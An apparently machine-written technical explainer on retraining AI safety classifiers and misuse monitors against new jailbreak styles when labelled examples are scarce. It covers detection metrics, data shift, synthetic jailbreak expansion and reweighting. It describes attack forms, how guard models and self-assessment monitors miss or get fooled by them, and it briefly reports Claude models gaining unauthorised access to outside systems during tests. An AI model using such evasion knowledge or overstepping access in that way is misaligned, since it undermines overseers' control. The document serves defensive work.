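# Updating AI safety classifiers for new attack styles when labelled examples are scarce

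## What a safety classifier does and why it falls behind

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that scores a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation as harmful or benign. Companies run classifiers alongside their language models because training the language model to refuse harmful requests fails too often. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or structuring input so that a model gives help it normally refuses. Jailbreaks that share a form, such as role play or an encoding, belong to the same attack style, even if users seek different kinds of harmful help with them. New styles appear faster than anyone can collect and label examples of them, so developers have to update a classifier from a handful of examples without making it worse at what it already does well.

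One reason to have a separate classifier is that a team can update it faster than a frontier language model. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months. A classifier can be far smaller. The open guard models tested in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) have between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters, and a team can retrain a model of that size in hours.

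### Kinds of classifier

The simplest arrangement has an input classifier, which scores the prompt, and an output classifier, which scores the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes such a pair at Anthropic, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier classifies the entire prompt. The output classifier works while the answer is being written. At every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a set threshold. Stopping is irreversible, so the highest estimate so far determines whether the answer is cut off, and one version of the training uses this running maximum as the prediction. An answer can look harmless without its prompt, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) instead uses an exchange classifier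 that scores the two together.

An activation probe is a small function trained on the protected model's activations, so it doesn't need a separate language model. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the protected model computes for each token at each layer as it processes a prompt. The simplest probe multiplies each token's vector by a fixed set of weights and averages the results over the prompt. The protected model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini.

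Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, because averaging dilutes the signal when only a small part of a long text is harmful. Kramár and colleagues improved the results by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. They also built a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. With the language model handling under 10% of inputs, the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

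Other guard models check different material. The baselines in *UniGuard* (2026) include one for the action records of AI agents and two that check text against a written policy. Large deployments combine several defences. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers and offline detection, and says it added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

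What a classifier produces is a score, usually between 0 and 1. A probe computes a raw number f(X) from the activations X, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into that range with the logistic function σ. The classifier flags the input if

σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where τ is the threshold, a number that the operator picks. A guard model built on a language model can supply a score too, as the probability it gives to "harmful" as its first output token.

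A system can respond to a flag without refusing the request. When a request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, is flagged, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, according to the company's announcement as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes another Anthropic system, a monitor that only marks conversations for later review.

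Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Many papers report its complement, the false negative rate, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the classifier wrongly flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%, so more than half of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 1%.

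F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same quantity plus the number of false alarms and misses. Here that is 160 / (160 + 99 + 20), or 0.57. F1 depends heavily on the mix of harmful and benign inputs in the test set. On 100 harmful and 100 benign inputs, the same classifier makes one false alarm instead of 99, and its F1 rises to 0.88.

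Lowering τ catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Plotting detection rate against false positive rate for every possible τ gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC is convenient for comparing models without fixing a threshold, but most of the area comes from false positive rates no operator would accept. Piet and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 1% or 0.1% and report the attacks missed at that rate, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

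Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful output from the whole system, despite all its defences. A jailbreak may get past the classifier and still fail because the language model refuses. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model without classifiers refused 14% of the jailbreak attempts held out for testing, and the same kind of model with improved classifiers refused over 95%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

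### Unfamiliar forms and new harms

Piet and colleagues split a malicious prompt into an exploit, which is the wording that gets around the safety training, and a payload, which is the harmful request itself. The split is useful because either part can be new.

In form novelty, an attacker makes a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar way. Ming and colleagues give three examples from the traffic of Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company: rewriting into classical Chinese, role play, and the use of mathematical symbols. A classifier learns whichever features of its training text correlated with the label "harmful", and many of these are features of wording. When an attacker changes the vocabulary and syntax, those features disappear, although the request is the same.

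In content novelty, by contrast, the phrasing is ordinary but the training data never covered the harm, such as requests for help with gambling or a kind of misinformation that reads like plain prose. These inputs contain no exploit to detect, and searching for odd-looking inputs will not help much either, since on the surface they look like ordinary requests.

The errors also differ in direction. The classifier that Sangfor had in service at the end of March 2026 caught only 42.58% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97.38% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.87% of harmless ones, in effect treating role play as proof of harm. The F1 score obscures this problem. Role play scored 84 against 52 for gambling, partly because the role-play test set held about two harmful inputs for each benign one (the ratio follows from the published rates). These are a vendor's figures from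 its own traffic, but the pattern is plausible for any classifier whose training data contained role play mostly as an attack. A new form can therefore "escape" either by getting through or by setting off so many false alarms that the classifier is no use on that kind of text.

Size and general skill do not protect a classifier against either kind of novelty. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored an F1 of 88.5 on Aegis, a standard public benchmark, but 21.2 on Sangfor's set of misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Ming and colleagues ran eight open models on the Sangfor set, and none scored above 27.1. The topic may exaggerate the weakness, because what counts as misinformation about territory depends on whose rules apply.

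Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 145 newly written prompts, and all ten did worse on them than on public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into the training data. His new prompts may also be harder, since many present the request as business or research, and 135 of the 145 are harmful, which makes accuracy on them almost the same as detection rate. Under either explanation, a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a classifier will catch new attacks.

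### Why labelled examples are scarce

Developers can update a classifier by training it on labelled examples of the new attack, but real attacks are rare in traffic. An accident at Anthropic, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), gives some idea of how rare. For eleven months, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors who give feedback on its models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

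Contractors' exchanges may not represent public use, and this check could only count what Sonnet 5 recognised. Still, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise around 133,000 false alarms on that many exchanges, with few real cases, if any, among them.

Judging a suspicious case takes expertise. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous pathogen. Anthropic leaned towards the more harmful interpretation partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. An annotator who knew neither the field nor the institute would have had little basis for judging the request. The problem is larger in computer security, where attackers and defenders make very similar requests. At Sangfor, the manual process of annotating,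 training and inspecting failures took 40 to 90 hours for each new threat, and the team could handle three or four threats a month.

No one chooses which examples turn up first, either. Sangfor gets its examples from customer complaints, internal attack exercises, preprints and security forums. A bank, for instance, noticed the gambling requests. Anthropic invites outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Examples collected this way are a convenience sample, so the first twenty of a style may all come from one author, use one template and involve one kind of harm. A classifier trained on them can learn the template or the topic instead of the style.

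### Three changes in the data

Write x for an input and y for its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, p(y) is the share of harmful and benign inputs, and p(y | x) is the probability that the policy in force labels a given input as harmful. Each can change after training. The three hang together through the identity

p(y = 1) = Σ p(y = 1 | x) p(x)

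with the sum running over all inputs.

A new attack style changes p(x), the distribution of prompts. Prompts that were very rare when the team collected its training data become common, and the classifier has to extrapolate to them. Piet and colleagues assume that only p(x) and p(y) change, while the label of a given prompt stays the same. These changes alone raised a fixed detector's miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Benign traffic also changes as users find new uses for a model, which tends to cause false positives.

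A change in p(y) is easy to overlook. Take the classifier in the table and let the harmful share fall from 1% to 0.1%, with the harmful and the benign inputs each looking just as before. Detection rate and false positive rate stay where they were, yet precision drops from 45% to about 7%. Training makes the same problem worse, because developers often train on roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign examples. If π is the harmful share in training and π′ the share in service, Bayes' rule corrects the odds that a score implies:

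odds in service = odds from the score × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

For a well-calibrated classifier trained on balanced data, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that an input is harmful. Where only 1% of traffic is harmful, the same score means odds of about 1 to 11, a probability of roughly 8%. An operator who knows π′, the harmful share of traffic, can correct for this by moving the threshold, without retraining.

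A change in p(y | x) is a change of policy, which gives the same text a different correct label. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues take their labels from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, so editing the list changes the labels. Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards on a public model during 2026, according to The Next Web. Labels can also change without an edit. Anthropic's draft framework for cyber jailbreaks, which SecurityBrief New Zealand describes, reserves its severe rating for techniques that give an attacker more than public tools already offer, or that make a harmful task materially easier. The verdict on the same prompt can therefore change as public tools improve.

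From outside, it can be hard to tell a policy change from a corrected error. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's filter in June 2026. Soon afterwards, the model answered it normally. The team updating a classifier needs to know whether the policy has changed. If only the input distribution p(x) has changed, the team can reuse every old label, but if the policy has changed, some of those labels are now wrong.

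### Two ways to retrain

Pooled retraining means training a fresh classifier on all old and new examples together. The training data still covers the old skills, but the new examples may be too few to affect what the classifier learns. Training minimises the average error over the pool. Sangfor's classifier, for example, started from about 200,000 records, so 100 new examples would make up only 0.05% of the average, and a model could get all of them wrong while barely raising it. Pooling also keeps any outdated labels.

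Fine-tuning means continuing to train the deployed classifier, mainly on the new examples. It is quicker than full retraining and gives the new attack nearly all the weight. But if the old examples are left out, the classifier can get worse on older attacks or benign traffic without any rise in the training error. Researchers call this decline forgetting. If the new batch is small and contains only attacks, the classifier can also fit it perfectly by flagging everything that shares their form, including benign requests.

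## Finding a new attack style and expanding a few examples

Before a team can retrain a classifier by either method, someone has to notice the new attack style and collect examples of it. The first examples come from user reports, red teams, outside researchers and monitoring of live traffic, and these sources tend to reveal different attacks.

A user report, like the bank's complaint to Sangfor about gambling requests, takes the developer almost no effort to obtain. But it arrives only when a customer notices the failure and objects to it, and someone who uses a jailbreak on purpose has no reason to report it. Red teams look for failures deliberately, and some work outside the developer's company. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research organisation METR among the bodies that have tested its models.

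Paying for submissions brings in more people. To test an early classifier, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works on nearly every harmful question in a field. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. One apparent success came from a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Because the classifier had caught the attack, retraining it on that example would have fixed nothing. A team therefore has to find out which part of the system failed before it acts on a submission.

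Red teams and researchers help more if they find the same jailbreaks as malicious users. In *Rapid Response*, a study of updating defences from a handful of observed jailbreaks, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out that developers are better placed if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use similar techniques. It also helps if people try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, before they use it for anything dangerous.

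Monitoring can find attacks that nobody wants to report, but the developer may not be allowed to train on them. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse spread over several requests. The customer's own security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic receives only metadata and cannot use the conversations for training. It could therefore learn of a new attack style without getting any examples, and would have to recreate the attack from a description.

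### Asking the model about its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes self-assessment, a monitor Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. Users don't see any of this, according to Business Today, and a flag only marks the conversation for later review.

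The method takes little extra computation because Claude stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed in a KV cache. It only has to process the added instruction and write a few tokens, whereas a separate monitor has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. A Hindi-language report by ABP Live, an Indian news site, says the check uses about ten extra tokens and less than 2% more computation, compared with up to 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. Ten tokens are too few for a sentence of explanation, so the figure presumably applies when there is nothing to explain. Because the check adds so little computation, Anthropic can run it on a large part of its traffic instead of a small sample, which matters when the attacks are rare.

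On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. A prompted classifier is a general language model that gets its instructions in the prompt, without training for the task. These percentages measure agreement with that classifier. An attack that both miss doesn't lower them, so the detection rate on a new attack style could be much lower.

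Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and has helped them improve their other classifiers. ABP Live reports that in August, self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 instances of material related to child abuse from a single customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the authorities. Because they all came from one customer, these instances may be much less varied as training data than one would expect from so many instances.

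Anthropic also tested the method on harms missing from its training data. Claude still detected 90% of fraud and cyberattack threats after researchers removed examples of them, according to *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. This is encouraging for new kinds of harmful content, although large language models are also trained on plenty of other text about fraud and hacking. Deliberate evasion is harder to catch. In an internal cybersecurity test with self-assessment as the only safeguard, attackers got through in 54% of cases, ABP Live reports.

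One reason may be that the model doing the judging is the one the attacker has just persuaded. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. If a false story convinces Claude that a request is legitimate, Claude may still believe the story when asked about it a moment later. A separate classifier was not part of the conversation, but it reads the same text, so attackers can write for it too. Peng and colleagues got one of their attacks past a guard model by adding text aimed at the guard. Using a separate classifier lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, which is a reason to run both kinds of check, as O'Shei expects companies to do.

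### What thirty examples cost

A flag is not yet a labelled example, because someone has to confirm it. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 carries the new attack, and that a monitor catches half of these and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. A million conversations then contain 100 attacks, of which the monitor catches 50. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so reviewers find about one attack in every 200 flags. In general,

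reviews per confirmed attack = 1 + f(1 − q) / (dq)

where q is the share of conversations with the attack, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Thirty confirmed examples take about 6,000 reviews. At five minutes each that is 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person.

The false positive rate matters more than the detection rate here, as a few variations on the example show:

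| Detection rate | False positive rate | Reviews for 30 examples | Conversations screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | about 6,000 | 600,000 |
| 100% | 1% | about 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 630 | 600,000 |
| 10% | 0.01% | about 330 | 3,000,000 |

Raising the detection rate to 100% only halves the work, while cutting false alarms to a tenth reduces it almost tenfold. For a company with a lot of traffic, the monitor in the last row takes the least work, even though it misses 90% of the attacks. But the thirty examples it finds would probably be the most obvious ones.

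Another way to save reviewers' time is to have a second model read the flags first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar approach, used to investigate incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it picked out. The investigators were looking for misbehaving models, not jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same. In the example above, suppose a second model forwards 90% of the real attacks among the flags and only 5% of the false alarms. People would then read about 360 conversations instead of 6,000. The real saving would be smaller, because a second monitor is more likely to misjudge a conversation that the first one misjudged.

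The calculation also counts an older attack as a false alarm, even though the monitor was right to flag it. Reviewers looking for a new style have to decide whether a conversation is harmful and whether its form is new, and they need to know the old styles well to judge whether the form is new.

### How blind spots enter the training set

Suppose the new style has two variants that are equally common, and the monitor catches 80% of the first and 20% of the second. Its overall detection rate is still 50%. But of thirty confirmed examples, about 24 will be of the first variant and only 6 of the second. Write d(x) for the probability that the monitor flags a particular attack x. The confirmed examples then follow

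p(x | attack, flagged) ∝ p(x | attack) · d(x)

so each attack appears in proportion to how common it is and how easily the monitor catches it. Where d(x) is zero, no amount of reviewing will produce an example.

A classifier trained on these examples learns most about the attacks that the monitor could already detect, and a test set drawn from the same flags won't reveal this. If the new classifier catches 95% of the first variant and 30% of the second, it will score 82% on that test set but catch only 62.5% of the actual attacks.

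Reading a random sample of unflagged traffic would give an unbiased picture, but finding attacks this way is far too slow. In the example, 50 attacks remain among some 990,000 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 to find one. Sampling works better for checking a particular assumption. After the lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, staff read a random 30 of the flagged transcripts that came from red-teaming, rather than dismissing them all, along with the 62 from elsewhere, The Next Web reports.

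Searching again with a different method can also find cases the first search missed. In the unauthorised-access investigation, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. For jailbreaks, a team can compare the monitor's flags with red-team submissions, or add a novelty detector like the one in AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that looks for inputs unlike its training data.

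### Turning one example into a thousand

Even thirty good examples are few for training a language model. Synthetic expansion produces more by having another language model imitate them. Peng and colleagues, who call this jailbreak proliferation, measured how much it helps. The models they used are now old, but their experiment is still useful because of its design.

They built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six published attack styles. For each style they made a training set, a test set in the same style and a test set in an altered variant that the defence had never seen:

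| Attack style | Altered variant for testing |
|---|---|
| A language model rewrites a prompt until it works | Adds translation and misspellings |
| The request sits inside another task | Uses a different kind of task |
| The prompt asks for a warning instead of a refusal | Adds another instruction about the answer |
| A long prompt shows a model complying many times | Shows more examples |
| The conversation escalates over several turns | Encodes the user's turns |
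| The request is in code | Uses a different code |

Each set used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and no request appeared in more than one set, so a classifier could not do well just by memorising them. The researchers assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak only after the answer has been sent. Self-assessment is a monitor that works roughly this way.

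To expand an observed jailbreak, the researchers gave it to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, together with a different harmful request. The model summarised how the jailbreak worked, then wrote a new prompt that used the same approach for the new request. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply so that it would not refuse. They made 1,000 attempts for each style, spread evenly over different harmful requests.

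They then compared five defences, all of which used the generated attacks and ordinary queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For guard fine-tuning, they further trained a guard model, Llama-Guard-2-8B, on the attacks and an equal number of benign queries, then adjusted its threshold so that the system would refuse about as often as before. The embedding defence turned each prompt into a vector representing its content and trained a small logistic regression on the vectors. For the regex defence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote text patterns to match each attack and revised any that also matched benign prompts.

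The remaining two defences involved no training. In the few-shot defence, the examples given to the guard model were the five known attacks most similar to the incoming prompt. For the defence prompt, Claude wrote short reminders of the target model's principles, and the system added a suitable one to the end of the user's prompt.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example of each style, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same styles and more than 15-fold on the altered variants, averaged over three protected models. The regex defence cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same styles but did much worse on the variants, as one would expect from patterns that match particular wording. All five defences generally improved with more observed examples.

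A 15-fold reduction may not stop a persistent attacker. If a variant's success rate falls from 30% to 2%, someone who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The benchmark's attackers also didn't study the updated defence before choosing their variants, though real attackers might.

To see how much the expansion contributed, Peng and colleagues varied the number of attempts from 0 to 1,000 per style, again starting from one observed example. With guard fine-tuning, the average attack success rate over both test sets fell from 12% to about 1.3%. They had repeated the examples in the smaller training sets until all sets were the same size, so the improvement came from more distinct examples rather than longer training. The attack success rate roughly halved with the regex and embedding defences and hardly improved with the defence prompt.

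Using a better generator helped less than generating more examples. Going from the weakest model, with 8 billion parameters, to the strongest, with up to 405 billion, cut the attack success rate under guard fine-tuning by about 40%, but the gains didn't rise steadily from weaker to stronger models. A team that can't use the best model can still gain a lot by generating more examples.

All five defences also refused more benign WildChat queries than before, though the increase was very small for guard fine-tuning. That small increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benign training examples also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning probably adapted the guard to that dataset. WildChat's filters had also removed inappropriate content, so the test contained few harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

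Anthropic has since taken up the approach. Its report on the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a set of protections against misuse of its models for weapons of mass destruction, includes an analysis of how well jailbreak rapid response works.

### Generating examples from a written policy

Expanding an observed attack produces examples that resemble it. Sharma and colleagues instead generated examples from the rules in their constitution. In their chemical-weapons example, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful, while explaining high-school chemistry is harmless.

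They gave these categories to a helpful-only model, a language model trained to help but not to refuse. The model wrote queries for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second language model removed queries and answers that had turned into refusals. The researchers then varied the text by translating it, paraphrasing it, changing the surrounding instructions and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.

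The team then used automated red teaming, giving a model descriptions of known techniques and asking it to write new attacks using the harmful queries. For long or multi-turn attacks, the model first wrote a template and then filled it in. The team also added large pools of harmless text collected from contractors, not users.

This arrangement is convenient for updates because the team specifies harmful content and attack style separately. It adds a category to the constitution for each new harm and a description of the technique for each new attack style. The model can apply each technique to queries from every category, so fifty categories and twenty techniques, for example, give a thousand combinations. One observed attack may be enough to write the description, but if the writer misunderstands why the attack works, every generated example will repeat the mistake.

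The model writes each query for a harmful or a harmless category, so every query starts with a label, and nobody has to review 6,000 flags to get one. The method cannot supply a technique that nobody has described yet, so the team still depends on monitoring and red teams to find new ones.

### Why attacks need benign counterparts

A classifier whose training data contains a new form only in attacks can learn to flag the form itself, much as Sangfor's classifier did with role play. Suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 prompts in deployment use role play, and 10 of those 1,000 are harmful. If the classifier flags all 1,000, 99% of those flags are wrong.

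The remedy is to add benign counterparts, which share an attack's form or its topic but ask for nothing harmful. For an attack that uses role play to ask for help with identity theft, the four combinations are:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | The new attack | A detective story told in character |
| Plain wording | A direct request for help with identity theft | A question about how banks prevent identity theft |

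When all four cells have roughly equal numbers of examples, neither form nor topic alone predicts the label, so the classifier has to use what the prompt asks for. Ordinary chat does not have this effect, because most of it shares neither the form nor the topic of the attack.

Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content was essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. The need is greatest in fields such as computer security, where most people who ask a model for help are defenders, according to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). The paper treats refusing a legitimate request as a failure and advises teams to agree on what counts as a violation before testing begins. Otherwise, two reviewers can easily give the same counterpart opposite labels.

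Oathout and colleagues also score the user's request separately from the model's answer. Labelling the two separately helps with training data too, because a single label for the whole conversation can be wrong for one of the classifiers. For example, if the model refuses a harmful request, the request is a harmful example for the input classifier, but the refusal is a benign example for the output classifier.

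A developer may decide to block every prompt that uses a given form, whatever it requests. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication, because the output classifier could not understand a coded answer without seeing the prompt. Some harmless users will want coded answers too, so this is a policy choice. The team should make that choice before writing the counterparts, because it determines how to label them.

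### Errors in generated examples

Generated prompts do not always contain the intended request. Peng and colleagues published some examples of this failure. One prompt was meant to be a request for ways to break into a secure network, but it was a request for ways to make access to the network secure. Another was meant to be a request for instructions for a weapon, but it was a request for help building an emergency warning device. The generator's safety training may have caused it to avoid the harmful requests.

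Both prompts were still labelled "harmful". They are in effect mislabelled benign counterparts, so they teach the classifier to block what it should allow. If 10% of 1,000 generated attacks had this problem, the classifier would train on 100 such prompts, more than three times the number of real examples in the earlier calculation. Using a helpful-only model reduces the risk. A person or a second model still has to check that each prompt makes the intended request, because filtering out refusals doesn't remove prompts that ask for something milder.

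Attacks can also end up among the benign examples. This hardly matters in ordinary traffic, because if 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 6,000 contains fewer than one on average. But a team looking for harmless counterparts picks prompts with the same form as the attack, and attacks are much more common among those. If 5% of those prompts are attacks and the monitor misses half, about 26 of every 1,000 unflagged prompts are attacks. The new classifier then learns to let through the same attacks the monitor misses. The team can avoid this by writing the harmless requests from scratch.

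Lack of variety is harder to fix. A thousand prompts based on one jailbreak may all keep its structure, and the gap between the 240-fold and 15-fold reductions suggests that this weakens protection when attackers change their approach. A team with thirty observed examples should expand all of them instead of generating a thousand prompts from the first. It also has to watch the proportions of each variant. If 24 of the thirty belong to one variant and 6 to another, generating the same number of prompts from each example preserves the monitor's bias. Generating 500 prompts for each variant corrects the proportions, although the second 500 are still based on only six real attacks.

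The generator's writing style can also mislead the classifier. In *Rapid Response*, a language model wrote the additional attacks, while the benign queries came from real users. A classifier trained on such data can partly learn to distinguish machine-written text from human-written text. Some of the test attacks were also machine-written, which may have made the results better than they would be against human attackers. If the same model writes both the attacks and their benign counterparts, the classifier can't use that model's style to tell them apart.

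## Retraining on old and new examples together

In pooled retraining, a team trains the classifier on the old examples together with the new attacks and their benign counterparts. The hard part is getting the few new examples to influence the classifier when there are so many old ones, and the usual ways of doing this have side effects.

### How much the new examples count

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives more probability to the wrong answer. The training data usually come from several sources, such as a public benchmark, red-team work and the new attack style. Write n_s for the number of examples from source s, N for the total and L_s for the average loss on that source. The pooled loss is

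L = Σ α_s L_s

where α_s, the weight of source s, equals n_s / N if every example counts once. With 200,000 old examples and 50 new ones, the new source has a weight of 0.025%. A team that wants to give it a weight of α has to count each new example w times, where

w = α / (1 − α) × (old examples ÷ new examples)

| New examples | Weight if each counts once | Factor w for a weight of 10% |
|---|---|---|
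| 50 | 0.025% | 444 |
| 500 | 0.25% | 44 |
| 4,000 | 2.0% | 5.6 |

At a weighting factor of 444, the classifier can lower the loss most easily by memorising the fifty prompts, and one mislabelled prompt counts as much as 444 old examples. Four thousand synthetic examples need a factor of only 5.6, so the risk of memorisation is much smaller, provided the examples really differ from each other.

One standard rule for choosing the weights gives every source the same total weight. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write it as a weight of 1 / (K n_s) for each example, where K is the number of sources and n_s is the number of examples in source s. With 200,000 old examples and 50 new ones, each new example would count 4,000 times as much as an old one. A milder rule samples from each source in proportion to the square root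 of its size. Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, in *SusFactor*, use this rule to train a small classifier for 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for new jailbreaks. Under this rule, each of the 50 new examples would count 63 times as much as an old one, and together they would have 1.6% of the total weight. With 4,000 new examples, each would count 7 times as much as an old one, and together they would have 12%.

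Class imbalance and source imbalance are easy to confuse, since a team can adjust weights to correct either. This pool has almost perfectly balanced classes:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Old sources | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| New attack style | 50 | 0 |

Correcting the class imbalance here leaves the new style's weight almost unchanged at 0.025%. Raising the weight of the new source causes a different problem, because that source contains only attacks. Suppose the old data include 50 harmless prompts in the same form as the new attacks. If every prompt counts once, the odds that a prompt in this form is harmful are even. If each new attack counts 444 times, the odds become 444 to 1, and the classifier learns to flag the form. Benign counterparts prevent this only if they get the same extra weight as the attacks.

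### Oversampling, loss weighting and undersampling

Oversampling draws the new examples more often, while loss weighting draws them at the normal rate and multiplies their loss. On average, both push the classifier in the same direction, but the individual training steps differ. Sangfor trains on batches of 12 examples. With 50 new examples among 200,050, only about one batch in 333 contains a new example. Under loss weighting with a factor of 444, that example makes up 98% of its batch's weight, so the classifier gets a large push from the new examples every few hundred steps and none in between. Many training programs also cap the size of a step, which would cancel much of the extra weight. Oversampling makes training steadier because it puts about one new example in every batch.

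Undersampling discards old examples instead. For 50 new examples to make up 10% of the training set, a team would have to keep only 450 old ones, losing most of the coverage that pooling was meant to preserve. With 4,000 new examples, it could keep 36,000 old ones. Discarding old examples may be acceptable if many of them are near-duplicates.

### Why weights can lose their effect

The weight given to an example can also stop mattering as training goes on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear effect. Networks trained with different class weights agreed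 with each other about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

The mathematics of the loss explains why. Let m be the log odds that the classifier gives to the correct label. The usual loss is log(1 + e^−m), which is close to e^−m once m is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e^−m = e^−(m − log w)

so a weight of 444 has the same effect as asking for log odds that are higher by log 444, or about 6. A network that can fit every training example keeps raising m for all of them as long as training continues. Eventually a difference of 6 is too small to move the boundary between harmful and benign.

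Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly, importance weights affect how fast training approaches the final boundary but not where that boundary lies. If the classes overlap, the classifier must get some examples wrong, and the weights still influence which ones.

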